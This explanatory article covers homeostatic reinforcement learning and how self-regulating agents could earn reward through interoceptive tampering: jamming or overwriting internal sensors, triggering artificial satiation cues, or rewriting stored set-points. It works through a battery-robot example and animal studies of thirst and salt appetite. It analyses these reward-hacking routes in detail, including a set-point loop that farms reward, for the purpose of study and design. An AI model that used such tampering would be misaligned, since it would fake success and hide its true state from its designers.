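# How self-regulating agents can tamper with their own internal sensors and set-points

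## How a self-regulating agent turns its internal state into reward

A self-regulating agent is an artificial system that earns reward for keeping internal variables, such as battery charge, temperature or simulated hunger, close to target values called set-points. The agent's sensing of its own internal state is called interoception. Because the reward depends on what the agent senses, the agent can earn it either by regulating the variable, as an animal does when it eats, or by interoceptive tampering, which earns the reward without regulating the variable. The agent can tamper by falsifying the sensor, producing the signs of relief without getting what it needs, or moving the set-point towards the current state. Interoceptive tampering is related to wireheading, in which an agent takes control of its reward signal instead of doing what the designer wanted the signal to reward.

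The idea behind such agents is older than machine learning. The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby described survival as keeping certain "essential variables" within bounds, and in 1943 the psychologist Clark Hull explained motivation as the reduction of bodily drives. Lee, Oh and colleagues (2023), in *Life-Inspired Interoceptive Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous and Adaptive Agents*, want to bring this idea into AI to make agents autonomous (able to pick goals from their own needs) and adaptive (able to survive when their surroundings change). Their examples include robots for space exploration and rescue, which must look after their own hardware with little human help. Horibe and Yoshida, in *Emergence of Implicit World Models from Mortal Agents*, discuss homeostasis, the maintenance of a stable internal state, as an open-ended objective for autonomous agents. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin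 (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, see an engineering advantage in that an agent could learn to meet several needs at once without anyone defining a reward outside its body. Candia-Rivera (2026), in *Interoceptive machine framework*, hopes for more robust decisions under uncertainty, with uses in assistive technology. Much of this is still a research plan, and the experiments that follow took place in small simulated worlds.

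### Reward from need

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. At each step it takes an action in its current state, moves to a new state and receives a number called the reward. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the agent looks for the policy that brings the most reward over time. Later rewards count for less because the agent multiplies a reward by a discount factor, γ, a number below one, for every step of delay. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 10 if it comes now, 9 if it comes one step later and 8.1 if it comes two steps later.

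The standard theory leaves the source of the reward to the designer, who might use the score in a game. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, derive it from the body instead. They were modelling animals, but their formulas carry over to machines. Write H for the internal state, a list of variables h₁, h₂ and so on, and s₁, s₂ and so on for the matching set-points. The drive is then a single number for how far the body is from where it should be:

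D(H) = (|s₁ − h₁|ⁿ + |s₂ − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

The constants m and n set the shape of the function. Drive is zero when every variable sits at its set-point and grows as any of them moves away. If an action has an outcome that changes the internal state by K (a meal that adds so much glucose, for instance), the reward is the resulting fall in drive:

r = D(H) − D(H + K)

The agent receives a positive reward when an outcome leaves its body closer to its set-points than before, and a negative reward when the outcome leaves it further away. Overshooting a set-point therefore brings a negative reward only if the body ends up further from it than it started.

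For example, a robot might have a single internal variable, its battery charge, which starts at 40 and has a set-point of 80. The drive is the absolute gap between the charge and the set-point (m = n = 1), so it also starts at 40. Each step on the charger adds a net 10 to the charge, and any other step loses 1. If the robot goes straight to the charger, four steps reduce the drive from 40 to 30, 20, 10 and 0, and each step earns a reward of 10. At a discount factor of 0.9, the rewards for this climb are worth 10 + 9 + 8.1 + 7.29 = 34.39. After that, a sensible policy is to let the charge fall to 75, take one step on the charger up to 85, and let it fall again. Repeating this forever lowers the total by only about 1.8.

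For the robot, every 10 points of charge are worth the same. Keramati and Gutkin prefer n larger than m and both larger than one, which makes the drive steeper the further the body is from its set-point. With n = 4 and m = 2, the robot's drive would be the square of the gap, so the first 10 points of charge would earn 700 (1,600 minus 900) and the last 10 would earn 100. This fits animal behavior, since a hungry animal works harder for the same pellet than a sated one. These constants also make the agent averse to risk, because one large deviation increases the drive more than several small ones, and they make a strong need reduce the reward for relieving a different one.

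### Why more reward means a steadier body

Keramati and Gutkin's central result is that, with discounting, the policy that collects the most of this reward is also the policy that keeps the discounted sum of drives lowest. The proof takes a few lines. Let the drive start at D₀ and pass through D₁, D₂ and so on until it reaches zero at the set-point. The discounted total of the rewards is

(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + …

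Every drive after the first appears twice, once with a minus sign and then, one step later and so multiplied by a further γ, with a plus sign. Collecting the terms gives

total reward = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The agent cannot change its starting drive, D₀. The bracket on the right is the discounted sum of deviations, and 1 − γ is positive, so whatever raises the total reward lowers the total deviation, and vice versa. The total reward also cannot exceed D₀, because the second term can only subtract from it. For the robot, the bracket is 30 + 18 + 8.1 = 56.1, so the total reward is 40 − 0.1 × 56.1 = 34.39, the same total as before.

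If γ equals one, the factor 1 − γ is zero and the deviations drop out. Suppose the robot first wanders for ten steps, letting its charge fall to 30, and then charges for five steps up to 80. Without discounting, it loses 10 and gains 50, for a total reward of 40, the same as if it had gone straight to the charger. A detour that nearly drained the battery would also earn 40, provided the robot still got back and charged to 80. At γ = 0.9, the ten-step detour is worth about 7.77 and the direct route about 34.39, so the robot has a reason to charge sooner.

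Keramati and Gutkin conclude that animals must discount the future to stay stable, and offer this as an explanation of why they do. That seems too strong. The requirement comes from basing reward on changes in drive, which cancel out over a round trip. An agent penalized at every step for its current drive could distinguish the two routes without discounting, at least over a finite stretch, because the drives add up to 60 on the direct route and 555 on the detour.

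Their model also has a limitation that matters for machines, because it assumes that the internal state doesn't change when the agent does nothing. An agent that reaches its set-point can therefore stop acting for good. *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* (Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues, 2021) removes this assumption. Its agent's internal state drifts by itself, like the robot's leaking battery, and time runs continuously. Maximizing reward is still equivalent to minimizing discounted deviation, because the value of a policy equals the starting drive plus the discounted deviation multiplied by the logarithm of γ, which is negative for any γ below one.

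The equivalence concerns the best policy, which an agent still has to learn. In one of Keramati and Gutkin's simulations, an agent started 30 units from its set-point with no prior knowledge and could move its internal state up or down one unit at a time. Over a million trials, it never strayed more than 40 units from the set-point. Another simulation dealt with anticipation, which a thermostat is not capable of. Ethanol lowers a rat's body temperature. When experimenters gave rats a cue before each daily injection, the drop faded over eight days. On the ninth day they gave the cue without the ethanol, and the rats' temperature rose above normal. The simulated agent also learned to warm itself in advance, because preventing a deviation let it avoid the punishment for that deviation.

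Learning can also fail, as Yoshida (2025) found in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning in Homeostatic Regulation*. The agent's energy level fell by 0.05 each step and rose by 0.12 with each meal, and the agent died if its energy strayed a full unit from the set-point. One of three options gave food, and which one it was changed occasionally. An agent that saw only its energy level survived only when the food stayed in one place for long. An agent that also received its last action and had a memory of past steps learned to follow the food.

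### Paying for change or charging for distance

The reward described so far is the difference form, which is positive when drive falls and negative when it rises. The level form instead sets the reward at every step to the negative of the current drive, r = −D. If drive is measured at the end of each step, the robot's climb earns rewards of −30, −20, −10 and then 0, which total −56.1 after discounting. This total is the bracket from the proof with its sign reversed, which is why the two forms favour the same behaviour. Laurencon and colleagues prove their result for the difference form, then have their agent minimise the discounted drive directly because the calculation is simpler.

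Reward shaping, a technique for speeding up learning, also shows how the difference and level forms are related. Yoshida and colleagues note that earlier work has linked it to homeostatic reward. Shaping adds a bonus for progress, designed so that the bonuses cancel over the whole course and leave the best policy unchanged. One step's drop in drive, D − D′, is exactly the sum of such a bonus, D − γD′, and a small penalty on the level of drive, −(1 − γ)D′. On this reading, the difference form is a scaled-down version of the level form with prompt feedback added.

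Yoshida, Daikoku and colleagues (2021), in *Embodiment Perspective of Reward Definition for Behavioural Homeostasis*, compared the reward definitions of earlier studies on an agent that had to learn its own low-level motor control. The difference form performed best, which suggests that the feedback helps. The difference form rewards a drop in drive once, when it happens, whereas the level form keeps the agent's penalty lower at every step for as long as the drive stays low.

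Designers can mix homeostatic reward with an ordinary task. Candia-Rivera subtracts a level-form penalty from the task reward at every step:

r = task reward − λ × (penalty for leaving the preferred ranges)

Here λ is the weight given to the body's state. He suggests that this may prevent success at the task from making up for internal collapse. But for any fixed λ, a large enough task reward outweighs a given penalty, so the protection depends on how the designer sets these values.

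### From the battery to the learner

A chain of physical parts and computations connects the charge in the battery to the robot's behaviour. The interoceptive channel is the part of this chain that runs from an internal variable, such as the battery's charge, through its sensor and estimate to the reward that the learner receives.

| Link | In the robot | What an agent could do there |
|---|---|---|
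| Variable | The charge in the cells | Raise it on the charger, which is honest regulation |
| Sensor | A gauge on the battery | Disturb the gauge or overwrite its reading (sensor falsification) |
| Estimate | Software that infers the charge from the reading and other cues | Supply cues that usually go with charging (artificial satiation) |
| Comparison | Subtraction of the estimate from the stored 80 | Rewrite the stored number (set-point shift) |
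| Drive | The absolute value of the gap | Replace the formula with one that gives a lower number |
| Reward | The fall in drive since the last step | Write a number directly into the reward signal |
| Learner | The program that adjusts behaviour to reward | Change how it learns, which by itself earns no reward |

Interoceptive tampering happens at the sensor, the estimate and the stored set-point. The drive formula and the reward signal are also vulnerable, but in much the same way as the scoring rule and reward signal of any other learning agent.

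An agent's design determines which links it can reach. A robot that can only drive forward, turn and dock has no direct means of changing its set-point. If it has a gripper and the gauge's cable runs along the outside of its body, it can reach the sensor. If its control program can write to the memory that holds the number 80, it can reach the set-point without moving. The robot does not need to understand any of this beforehand. An accidental knock on the gauge that makes the reading jump towards 80 earns reward just as charging does, and reinforcement learning strengthens whatever action came before the reward.

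Some agents, such as Laurencon and colleagues', receive only the difference between their internal state and their set-point, not either value itself. For the robot, that difference starts at −40. It becomes zero if the battery charges to 80, if the gauge falsely reads 80, or if someone changes the set-point to 40. A learner that sees only the difference cannot tell these cases apart.

Candia-Rivera distinguishes interoceptive variables, which directly influence the agent's control, from passive telemetry, which doesn't. A battery display that only a technician looks at is telemetry, so an error in it doesn't change the robot's reward. If the reward depends on the same gauge, as the proposals for interoceptive AI require, a false reading can raise the robot's reward.

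The equivalence result offers no protection here, because it holds for whatever number goes into the drive function. If that number is an estimate of the charge, maximising reward keeps the estimate near the stored set-point. The true charge stays near 80 only as long as both the estimate and the stored set-point are correct. Keramati and Gutkin assume that the agent fully observes its internal state and that its set-point stays fixed, and they leave relaxing both assumptions to future work. Where their model uses estimated outcomes, they require the estimates to be unbiased.

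The simulations also leave open whether an agent can tamper with its internal sensors. In Yoshida's experiment, the energy level and the agent's sense of it are the same variable, so the reading cannot be false. Candia-Rivera's equations include a random term that can represent estimation errors, but the agent doesn't choose this noise. Lee and colleagues separate internal and external states in their models and let them interact only through a boundary, as the skin mediates between the weather and body temperature. This describes how the world acts on the internal variable, but doesn't settle whether the agent can change how that variable is measured.

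## False readings and artificial satiation

In sensor falsification, an agent changes the reading of an internal variable without changing the variable itself. A robot can raise its battery reading without charging the battery, for instance, by jamming the gauge or overwriting the number it sends. In artificial satiation, the agent leaves its sensors working but produces a cue that normally comes with relief. The agent's software (or an animal's nervous system) treats the cue as relief, although the need remains. For example, a robot can dock at a charger that has no power, and its software treats the electrical contact as charging.

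### A jammed gauge and a dead charger

The robot from the previous section starts with a charge of 40 and has a set-point of 80. Each step on a working charger adds a net 10, and any other step subtracts 1. The table follows the robot for four steps. The dead charger has two rows because a designer can let the contact cue affect either the robot's predicted gain or its estimate of its current charge.

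| What the robot does | True charge | Gauge reading | Computed drive | Rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a working charger | 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 | 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 | 40, 30, 20, 10, 0 | 10, 10, 10, 10 |
| Jams the gauge at 80 | 40, 39, 38, 37, 36 | 40, 80, 80, 80, 80 | 40, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 40, 0, 0, 0 |
| Uses a dead charger, where contact counts as a predicted gain of 10 | 40, 39, 38, 37, 36 | 40, 39, 38, 37, 36 | 40, 41, 42, 43, 44 | 10, 10, 10, 10 |
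| Uses a dead charger, where contact adds 10 to the estimated charge | 40, 39, 38, 37, 36 | 40, 39, 38, 37, 36 | 40, 30, 20, 10, 0 | 10, 10, 10, 10 |

Jamming the gauge gives an immediate reward of 40, the most the agent could get from this starting point without tampering. Charging gives 34.39 after discounting. The difference is larger under the level form, where charging incurs a total penalty of 56.1 and jamming incurs none.

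Instead of jamming the gauge, the robot could add a constant 40 to the reading, which would still rise and fall with the battery. The robot would still charge whenever the reading dropped below 80, so it would keep its true charge near 40. From the outside, it would appear to regulate its charge properly, but around the wrong value.

A reading can also have the wrong scale. Uchida, Hikida and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneous appetite patterns in depression*, simulated this by multiplying the gap between the internal state and its ideal value by a constant, η, while the true state changed as usual. Their agent started hungry, at 100 with an ideal of 200, and could eat or do nothing. With η at 0.3, it ate less often, got less reward per meal and collected more punishment in total. They attribute this to the weaker signal of deficiency. With one nutrient, η multiplies every reward by the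 same number (about 0.67 here), so the best policy stays the same, but the agent follows it less reliably. It chooses at random, with odds that depend on the differences in expected reward, so shrinking those differences makes its choices more haphazard.

The two routes also differ in whether the robot can find its mistake. After four steps at the dead charger, the robot's gauge still correctly reads 36, so its software can discover that touching this charger doesn't charge the robot. A robot that has jammed its gauge has lost the information it would need to find the mistake.

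### Reward from a predicted gain

Artificial satiation has a formal source in Keramati and Gutkin's model. Digestion is slow, but an animal's brain responds to food almost immediately. They therefore suppose that taste and smell supply an estimate, K̂, of what a meal will do to the body, and that the animal computes its reward from this estimate:

r = D(H) − D(H + K̂)

The body, however, changes by the real effect, K, so the next internal state is H + K. Adding and subtracting the true new drive splits the reward in two:

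r = [D(H) − D(H + K)] + [D(H + K) − D(H + K̂)]

The first bracket is the real fall in drive. These falls cancel over time as in the equivalence proof, so their discounted total cannot exceed the starting drive. The second bracket is the error in the prediction, and nothing makes these errors cancel. On the robot's first step at the dead charger, the real change is 40 − 41 = −1 and the error is 41 − 30 = 11, so the reward is 10. If the prediction never changes, the robot can collect 10 at every step until the battery is empty. That takes 40 steps, and the rewards total about 98.5 after discounting.

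That is far more than the intended maximum of 40. A robot that followed this reward would prefer a dead charger to a working one, because the working charger fills the battery in four steps and then stops being rewarding, while the dead one never fills it and so stays rewarding.

Keramati and Gutkin acknowledge that the equivalence result requires K̂ to be an unbiased estimate of K, but that condition is slightly too weak. Suppose drive is the square of the gap, and a meal really leaves a gap of 10, for a drive of 100. An estimator that predicts a gap of 5 half the time and 15 the other half is right on average about the gap, but its average predicted drive is 125. The estimate has to be right about the drive after the meal, and an unbiased estimate of K doesn't ensure that when the drive function is curved.

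A more serious problem is that "unbiased" describes an average over some set of outcomes, and the agent influences which outcomes it gets. If nine chargers in ten work, a prediction of 10 from the contact cue is close on average. But an agent that learns where reward is plentiful will end up at the charger where the prediction is most wrong in its favour, rather than sampling all ten evenly.

Learning can reduce the error. Duriez, Bergerot and colleagues (2023), in *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding*, let the agent correct its estimate after each experience:

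new K̂ = old K̂ + ε(K − old K̂)

Here ε is a learning rate. With ε = 0.1, the robot's prediction for the dead charger starts at 10 and moves towards the true value of −1. It drops below zero after 23 steps, by which time the charge has fallen from 40 to 17. The correction works only if the gauge is accurate and the robot can tell the dead charger from the working ones. If all chargers give the same cue, the robot has a single estimate for all of them, and bad experiences at the dead one make it undervalue the others.

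### Cues that mislead the reward

Biologists have studied something close to this in thirsty animals. Keramati and Gutkin recount an experiment in which two groups learned to peck a green key for water, which they drank. The experimenters then disconnected the green key and introduced a yellow one. The yellow key delivered water to the mouth for one group and the same amount directly into the stomach for the other, through a surgical opening called a fistula. Both groups gradually stopped pecking the green key. The animals that could drink pecked the yellow key more and more, then slowed down as their thirst went away. The animals with the fistula showed no interest in the yellow key, even though it would have relieved their thirst.

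In another test, the animals received water through both the mouth and the stomach in various proportions. They stopped responding after the same total amount, whatever the division. Together, the results suggest that the taste or feel of water supplies the reward and the water itself ends the thirst. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agents reproduced both results, but this is weaker support than it seems, because they set the estimated effect of stomach water to zero, which left the agents no reason to press a key for it.

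In artificial satiation, an animal gets the cue without the relief, as when it drinks salt water. Water through a fistula does the reverse, giving relief without the cue. In *Dopamine subsystems that track internal states*, Grove, Gray and colleagues (2022) gave thirsty mice a solution salty enough to dehydrate them. Mice that had never tasted it drank about as much of it as they did of water. While they drank, many of their dopamine neurons, which researchers associate with learning from reward, became active. With plain water, a second wave of activity followed about ten minutes after the mice started drinking, as the water reached the blood. This second wave did not occur with salt water.

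The second wave mattered for learning. The researchers offered mice two flavours and connected the drinking spout to a pump, so that each lick of one flavour sent an equal volume of water into the stomach and each lick of the other sent saline. After three one-hour training sessions, the mice strongly preferred the flavour paired with water. They did not learn this preference when the researchers silenced the dopamine neurons only after taking the bottle away. This looks like a biological version of the correction rule, in which the delayed effect on the body changes the value of the taste. Mice can also learn to avoid very salty solutions after one experience, so Grove and colleagues used only naive animals for that test.

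Lithium produces a false reward in the same way. Rats that lack sodium seek out salty solutions, and they like lithium chloride as much as sodium chloride, probably because lithium activates the same taste fibres. But lithium doesn't reduce the sodium deficit. Duriez and colleagues fitted simulated rats to data on the choice between sodium and potassium, then offered them sodium and lithium. The simulated rats chose each with a probability of about 0.4, but equal preference was close to inevitable because the researchers had given the two salts the same starting estimate. The simulation shows that a shared cue is enough to explain the real rats' behaviour, but it cannot show that rats compute anything like K̂.

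Keramati and Gutkin explain the appeal of saccharin, which is sweet but has no calories, as another overestimate based on taste. They report no data on this, and their own model offers a second explanation. For very palatable foods, they add a bonus, T, that doesn't depend on need:

r = D(H) − D(H + K) + T

The two explanations lead to different predictions. An agent that only overestimates saccharin should lose interest once it is full, since more food would take it past its set-point, while an agent with the bonus should keep eating. In the simulations, agents that began 50 units below their set-point settled at the set-point when given normal food and above it when given palatable food with the same nutritional content. Only the overestimate is artificial satiation, because the bonus rewards something other than relief and so involves no false belief about the body.

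### Cues that mislead satiety

In all of these cases an animal finds something rewarding that doesn't meet its need. A cue can also make the need seem smaller than it is, so that the animal stops too early. This can happen with thirst because the brain's thirst signal includes a prediction. Zimmerman, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Thirst neurons anticipate the homeostatic consequences of eating and drinking*, recorded thirst-promoting neurons in mice and found that they combine signals from the mouth with information about the blood. The neurons' activity therefore reflects both the current fluid balance and where it is heading.

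Sham drinking, in which water passes through the mouth but is never absorbed, isolates the first of these signals. In the preprint *A learned oral signal drives long-lasting thirst satiation*, Liu, Namkung and colleagues (2026) recorded thirst neurons during sham drinking. The neurons quickly became less active and the animals less thirsty, in proportion to how much they had drunk. The neurons stayed less active for tens of minutes after drinking stopped. Licking or swallowing alone did not produce this effect.

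This conflicts with Keramati and Gutkin's claim that satiation depends only on what reaches the body. Their evidence was the experiment that divided water between mouth and stomach, but all the water in that experiment eventually reached the body. The water put into the stomach may also have had its own fast effect, since *Temporally and Spatially Distinct Thirst Satiation Signals* describes a separate satiation signal from the gut. Sham drinking better tests what the mouth can do alone, so the newer result should carry more weight on that question, even though it is a preprint.

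The drop in thirst-neuron activity faded with repeated sham drinking, and experiments with salt water showed that the learning could go in both directions. *The Neural Basis of Pre-gastric Satiation*, a dissertation from the University of California, San Francisco, describes the same fading in rats. So animals correct a false prediction of relief, as an agent with the updating rule would.

But the correction may affect reward and satiety at different speeds. If one learned estimate controlled both, repeated sham drinking should make water less rewarding as well as less quenching, and the animals should lose interest in it. If they instead kept drinking eagerly after the water had stopped relieving their thirst, separate estimates would have to control reward and satiety.

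The correction can also come late. Suppose the robot's software adds 10 to the estimated charge for every docked step, subtracts 1 for every other step, and checks the gauge only on every tenth step. The robot spends four steps at the dead charger, which brings its estimate to 80, then wanders until the estimate is 75 at step nine. At step ten the gauge reads 30, the computed drive jumps from 5 to 50, and the robot receives a reward of −45. Without discounting, its rewards add up to −10, which matches the real change in drive. With a discount factor of 0.9, they add up to about 14.3, compared with −6.5 for doing nothing and 31.3 for using a working charger and then wandering. The late correction makes the dead charger worse than the working one, but a robot with no working charger nearby would still do better by docking at the dead one than by doing nothing.

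Hunger works in a similar way. AgRP neurons, a small group of brain cells that drive eating, become more active as an animal goes without food. *Sustained NPY signaling enables AgRP neurons to drive feeding* notes that their activity falls within seconds when a hungry animal sees or smells food, often before it takes a bite. The size of the drop depends on how much food the animal needs and how many calories the cue predicts, according to *Ghrelin signalling in AgRP neurons links metabolic state to the sensory regulation*. Yet the animal still goes on to eat, so the drop by itself is poor evidence that a cue has ended hunger. Better evidence would be that the animal eats less.

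The neural and behavioural evidence on the sweetener sucralose doesn't fully agree. In *Sequential appetite suppression by oral and visceral feedback to the brainstem*, Ly, Oh and colleagues (2023) recorded PRLH neurons, brainstem cells that restrain eating. When mice licked sucralose, these cells responded about as strongly as they did to glucose. The cells did not respond when the researchers infused sucralose into the stomach, and most of the response to licking was lost in mice with a severely impaired sense of taste. This looks like a brief form of artificial satiation, because the cells mainly limit how long a burst of licking lasts. A different group of cells tracks how much food has reached the gut and produces fullness that persists for tens of minutes. The San Francisco dissertation also found that the early satiation from food depends on the mouth detecting calories, and that sweetness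 alone isn't enough. Sweeteners probably produce false readings of reward more than of satiety.

Experimenters can also bypass cues and alter the need signal itself, which is closer to sensor falsification. In *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal*, researchers used light to stimulate the thirst neurons of mice that had already had enough water. The mice took 508 licks on average, compared with 3 for the controls. Silencing AgRP neurons has the opposite effect, and animals may stop eating to the point of starvation. Because people made these interventions, they don't show whether an animal would choose to alter its own signals. *Striatal Dopamine Signals and Reward Learning* hints at a motive, reporting that stimulation of thirst neurons is negatively reinforcing, so animals act to end or avoid it. An agent that disliked its need signal and could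 switch it off would have a reason to do so, whether or not it had drunk anything.

### Cases that strain the definitions

Repairing a faulty gauge is the simplest case that is hard to classify. Suppose the robot's battery holds 60 and the gauge reads 40. If the robot recalibrates the gauge, the reading changes but the battery's charge doesn't, which exactly fits the definition of sensor falsification. The robot also earns a reward of 20 for the repair, the same as it would for falsely raising the reading by that amount.

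Recalibration makes the reading follow the charge more closely, and falsification makes it follow less closely or with a larger error. Adding this difference to the definition lets it classify both the repair and the jam correctly. Requiring only that the new reading be wrong would not be enough, because a gauge jammed at 80 is correct whenever the battery happens to hold 80.

A robot can bias its readings even if every repair it makes is accurate. If a gauge reads 60 when the battery holds 40, the robot loses 20 by correcting it. A robot that chooses when to recalibrate therefore has a reason to fix the gauges that read too low and ignore those that read too high. The remaining errors would then all favour the robot.

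Warming a sensor with a lamp resembles both artificial satiation and falsification. Suppose a robot that has to keep its body at a certain temperature is too cold and holds a lamp to its thermometer. The thermometer still measures its own temperature correctly, which suggests artificial satiation. But its reading is meant to track the temperature of the body, and it no longer does, which suggests falsification.

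A second sensor can help distinguish a false reading from artificial satiation. A thermometer deeper in the body would give a different reading from the one warmed by the lamp, though both measure the same quantity, so the lamp falsifies the reading. A second contact sensor at the dead charger would give the same reading as the first, because there is contact. The error is the software's inference that charge is flowing. This test has limits. If the robot treats skin temperature as one clue among several to its core temperature, warming the skin is artificial satiation, even though the lamp and the thermometer are the same. And if the lamp is strong enough to warm the whole robot, it is a heater, and using it is genuine regulation.

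The classification of an appetite suppressant depends on how it works. A drug that blocks the signal of an energy deficit would falsify a reading, whereas one that imitates the signals of a meal would produce artificial satiation. Cholecystokinin, a gut hormone that carries many of the signals of fat intake, can produce the second effect. When Ly and colleagues injected it into mice, the PRLH neurons responded although no fat had arrived. A drug that lowered the amount of energy the body defends would shift the set-point.

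Taking the drug may or may not be bad for the person. Someone whose appetite exceeds their needs may end up closer to a healthy weight with a suppressant than without one. The drug still interferes with the channel, but the interference makes up for an error elsewhere. Interoceptive tampering and failed regulation usually occur together, since a false signal usually leads to worse decisions, but either can occur without the other.

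### A gauge with no body behind it

Many simulated agents, unlike batteries and animals, have no underlying quantity that could differ from the reading. In *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning*, Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues (2024) trained a simulated four-legged animal to walk around and collect red and blue balls of food. Its nutritional state consisted of two numbers, each with a target of zero. Both fell slowly, and in the basic version each ball raised the matching number by 0.1. The researchers call this state "entirely hypothetical" because it represents no actual nutrient.

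Suppose such an agent could write to the memory that holds the two numbers and set both to zero. It would be hard to say whether the agent was falsifying a reading or feeding itself, because each number is both the state and the reading of it. In a robot, by contrast, the battery's charge and the record of that charge are separate and can disagree.

In one variant of the simulation, the level of one nutrient stays constant because the simulated body instantly discards any of it that the animal eats. Yoshida and colleagues point out that this is mathematically equivalent to ignoring that nutrient's deviation from its set-point. The same change to the program can therefore be interpreted as a change to the animal's metabolism or to its reward.

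One way to justify calling a reading "false" is to look for other things that depend on the number. In this simulation, the animal's survival does, because it dies if either number moves more than one unit from its target. If the program kept one copy of the number for the reward and another for the death rule, an agent that altered only the first would have a false reading in the ordinary sense. It would register as well fed while the other copy moved towards death. An advantage of this test is that it doesn't depend on anybody's intentions. A battery that is really at zero stops the motors whatever its designer intended, and a rat that has eaten lithium is still short of sodium although nobody designed the rat.

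This argument fails if only the reward depends on the number, because then no second copy exists to contradict the first, and nothing else goes wrong when the agent sets the number to zero. The only remaining objection is to how the agent did it. Writing to memory defeats the purpose if the designer wanted an agent that learns to find food, but it is a success if the designer wanted to see whether an agent could keep a number near zero by any available means. The code and the act are identical in both cases, so whether the write counts as a failure therefore depends on the designer's purpose.

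The designer's purpose also matters a little when the agent has a body. The designer decides that the thermometer is there to measure the core and not the skin, and the lamp case depended on that choice. But once the designer has chosen, whether the reading follows the core temperature is a question of fact. With a purely simulated need, there is no such fact. It would be clearer to call the agent's write unauthorised than false, but only if the designer has specified which ways of changing the number the agent may use.

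## Shifting the set-point

In a set-point shift, an agent moves its target towards its present state instead of correcting that state. A robot with a battery charge of 40 and a set-point of 80 could replace the stored 80 with 40. Its gauge reading and its software's estimate of the charge would both remain accurate at 40, but the robot would no longer treat that level as a shortage.

Lowering the set-point and faking the reading have different effects when the robot uses its charge estimate for something other than reward. Suppose an errand takes 60 steps away from the charger. A robot that has jammed its gauge at 80 sets out and runs flat after 40 steps. A robot that has lowered its set-point works out correctly that it can't finish, though it may no longer have a reason to charge up for the errand.

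Reward-seeking behaviour alone may not show whether an animal's set-point has shifted or the animal is misreading its internal state. Keramati and Gutkin show this with the bonus, T, that they add to the reward for very palatable food. When drive is the square of the gap between the set-point and the internal state, a bonus of T on a meal that adds K has the same effect as raising the set-point, or underestimating the internal state, by T/(2K). If a meal adds 10 and the bonus is 100, an animal with a set-point of 80 eats as if its set-point were 85, or as if it were 5 units hungrier than it is. Experimenters could detect a constant bonus by varying the size of the meal, because the apparent shift would change with K and a real one wouldn't. To tell a real shift from a misreading, they would still need to find something else the animal uses its estimate of its internal state for.

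An agent could also tamper with the preferred ranges that Candia-Rivera uses in place of single targets, or with the weight he gives each variable. If the robot's range ran from 70 to 90, stretching it down to 40 would work like a set-point shift. Setting the weight on the battery variable to zero would also remove the penalty, but by changing the drive formula rather than the target.

### What the robot earns by lowering its target

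Keramati and Gutkin assume a fixed set-point, so their reward formula doesn't specify which value to use when the set-point changes during a step. For simplicity, we assume that rewriting the stored number takes no time, so the battery doesn't leak during the change.

If the program measures each drive against the set-point stored at that moment, shifting the set-point from 80 to 40 reduces the drive from |80 − 40| = 40 to |40 − 40| = 0 and earns a reward of 40. Charging to 80 earns the same reward before discounting, but less after discounting. The shift earns nothing if the program measures both drives against the same set-point, whether the old one (40 − 40 = 0) or the new one (0 − 0 = 0).

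| How the program scores a step | Shift from 80 to 40, at charge 40 | Charging to 80, discounted |
|---|---|---|
| Difference form, each drive against the set-point of its own moment | 40 | 34.39 |
| Difference form, both drives against the old set-point | 0 | 34.39 |
| Difference form, both drives against the new set-point | 0 | 34.39 |
| Level form, current drive against the current set-point | 0, and 0 at every later step if the charge stays at 40 | −56.1 |

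Shifting the target can benefit the robot even when the shift itself brings no reward, because it changes the rewards for later steps. Suppose the charger stands on a steep ramp, and the effort of each step on it lowers the robot's reward by 8. Charging to 80 would then bring a total reward of at most 6.88 after discounting. The robot could instead set its target to 0 and let the battery run down. Each step would bring the charge 1 closer to the target, and the discounted reward over the forty steps would total about 9.85, compared with about -9.85 if the target stayed at 80. Under the two rules that give no reward for the shift itself, the robot does best by setting its target to wherever the charge is already heading.

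These two rules also let the robot earn reward by repeating a loop, even when charging carries no penalty. The robot charges from 40 to 80 with the target at 80 and earns 40. It moves the target to 40 without penalty, lets the battery run down and earns another 40. Then it moves the target back to 80 and starts again. Each round takes 44 steps and earns 80 before discounting, although the robot ends where it began. The rule that does reward a single shift prevents this loop, because it measures each drive against the set-point at that moment. Each of the two target changes in the loop increases the drive by 40 and so carries a penalty of 40, which cancels the 80.

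Under the level form, the robot has a simpler motive to shift its target. If its charge stayed at 40 and its target at 80, it would receive a penalty of 40 at every step, for a discounted total of 400. Recharging reduces that total to 56.1, and shifting the target reduces it to zero. Even if the program applied the penalty once more using the old target, the total after shifting would be only 40.

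The scoring rule also affects how easily an agent learns to shift its set-point. If the shift itself earns a reward of 40, a single accidental write to memory is enough to reinforce it, but if the reward comes from many later steps, the agent has to learn or plan over more steps. All these motives depend on the agent valuing its future by the set-points it will have then. One proposed design has the agent use its present set-points instead.

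### Fever, altitude and allostasis

Bodies often change their own targets. In allostasis, the body does this in anticipation of need, whereas homeostasis in the narrow sense corrects a disturbance and returns to the same value. *Alcohol use and the pain system* explains that a fixed baseline suits surroundings where disturbances are occasional and brief, but under lasting strain the body does better to predict what levels it will need. *A Computational Hypothesis for Allostasis* quotes Sterling and Eyer's definition, in which the body continuously re-evaluates its needs and readjusts its parameters towards new set-points.

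Fever is a familiar example of a shifted set-point. On the usual account, an infection leads the brain to defend a higher temperature, which explains why someone whose temperature is already above normal can shiver and reach for a blanket. The set-point comes down again once the infection passes. Acclimatisation to altitude takes longer. Over several days in thin air, people come to breathe more heavily, and the carbon dioxide in their blood settles at a lower level than at sea level.

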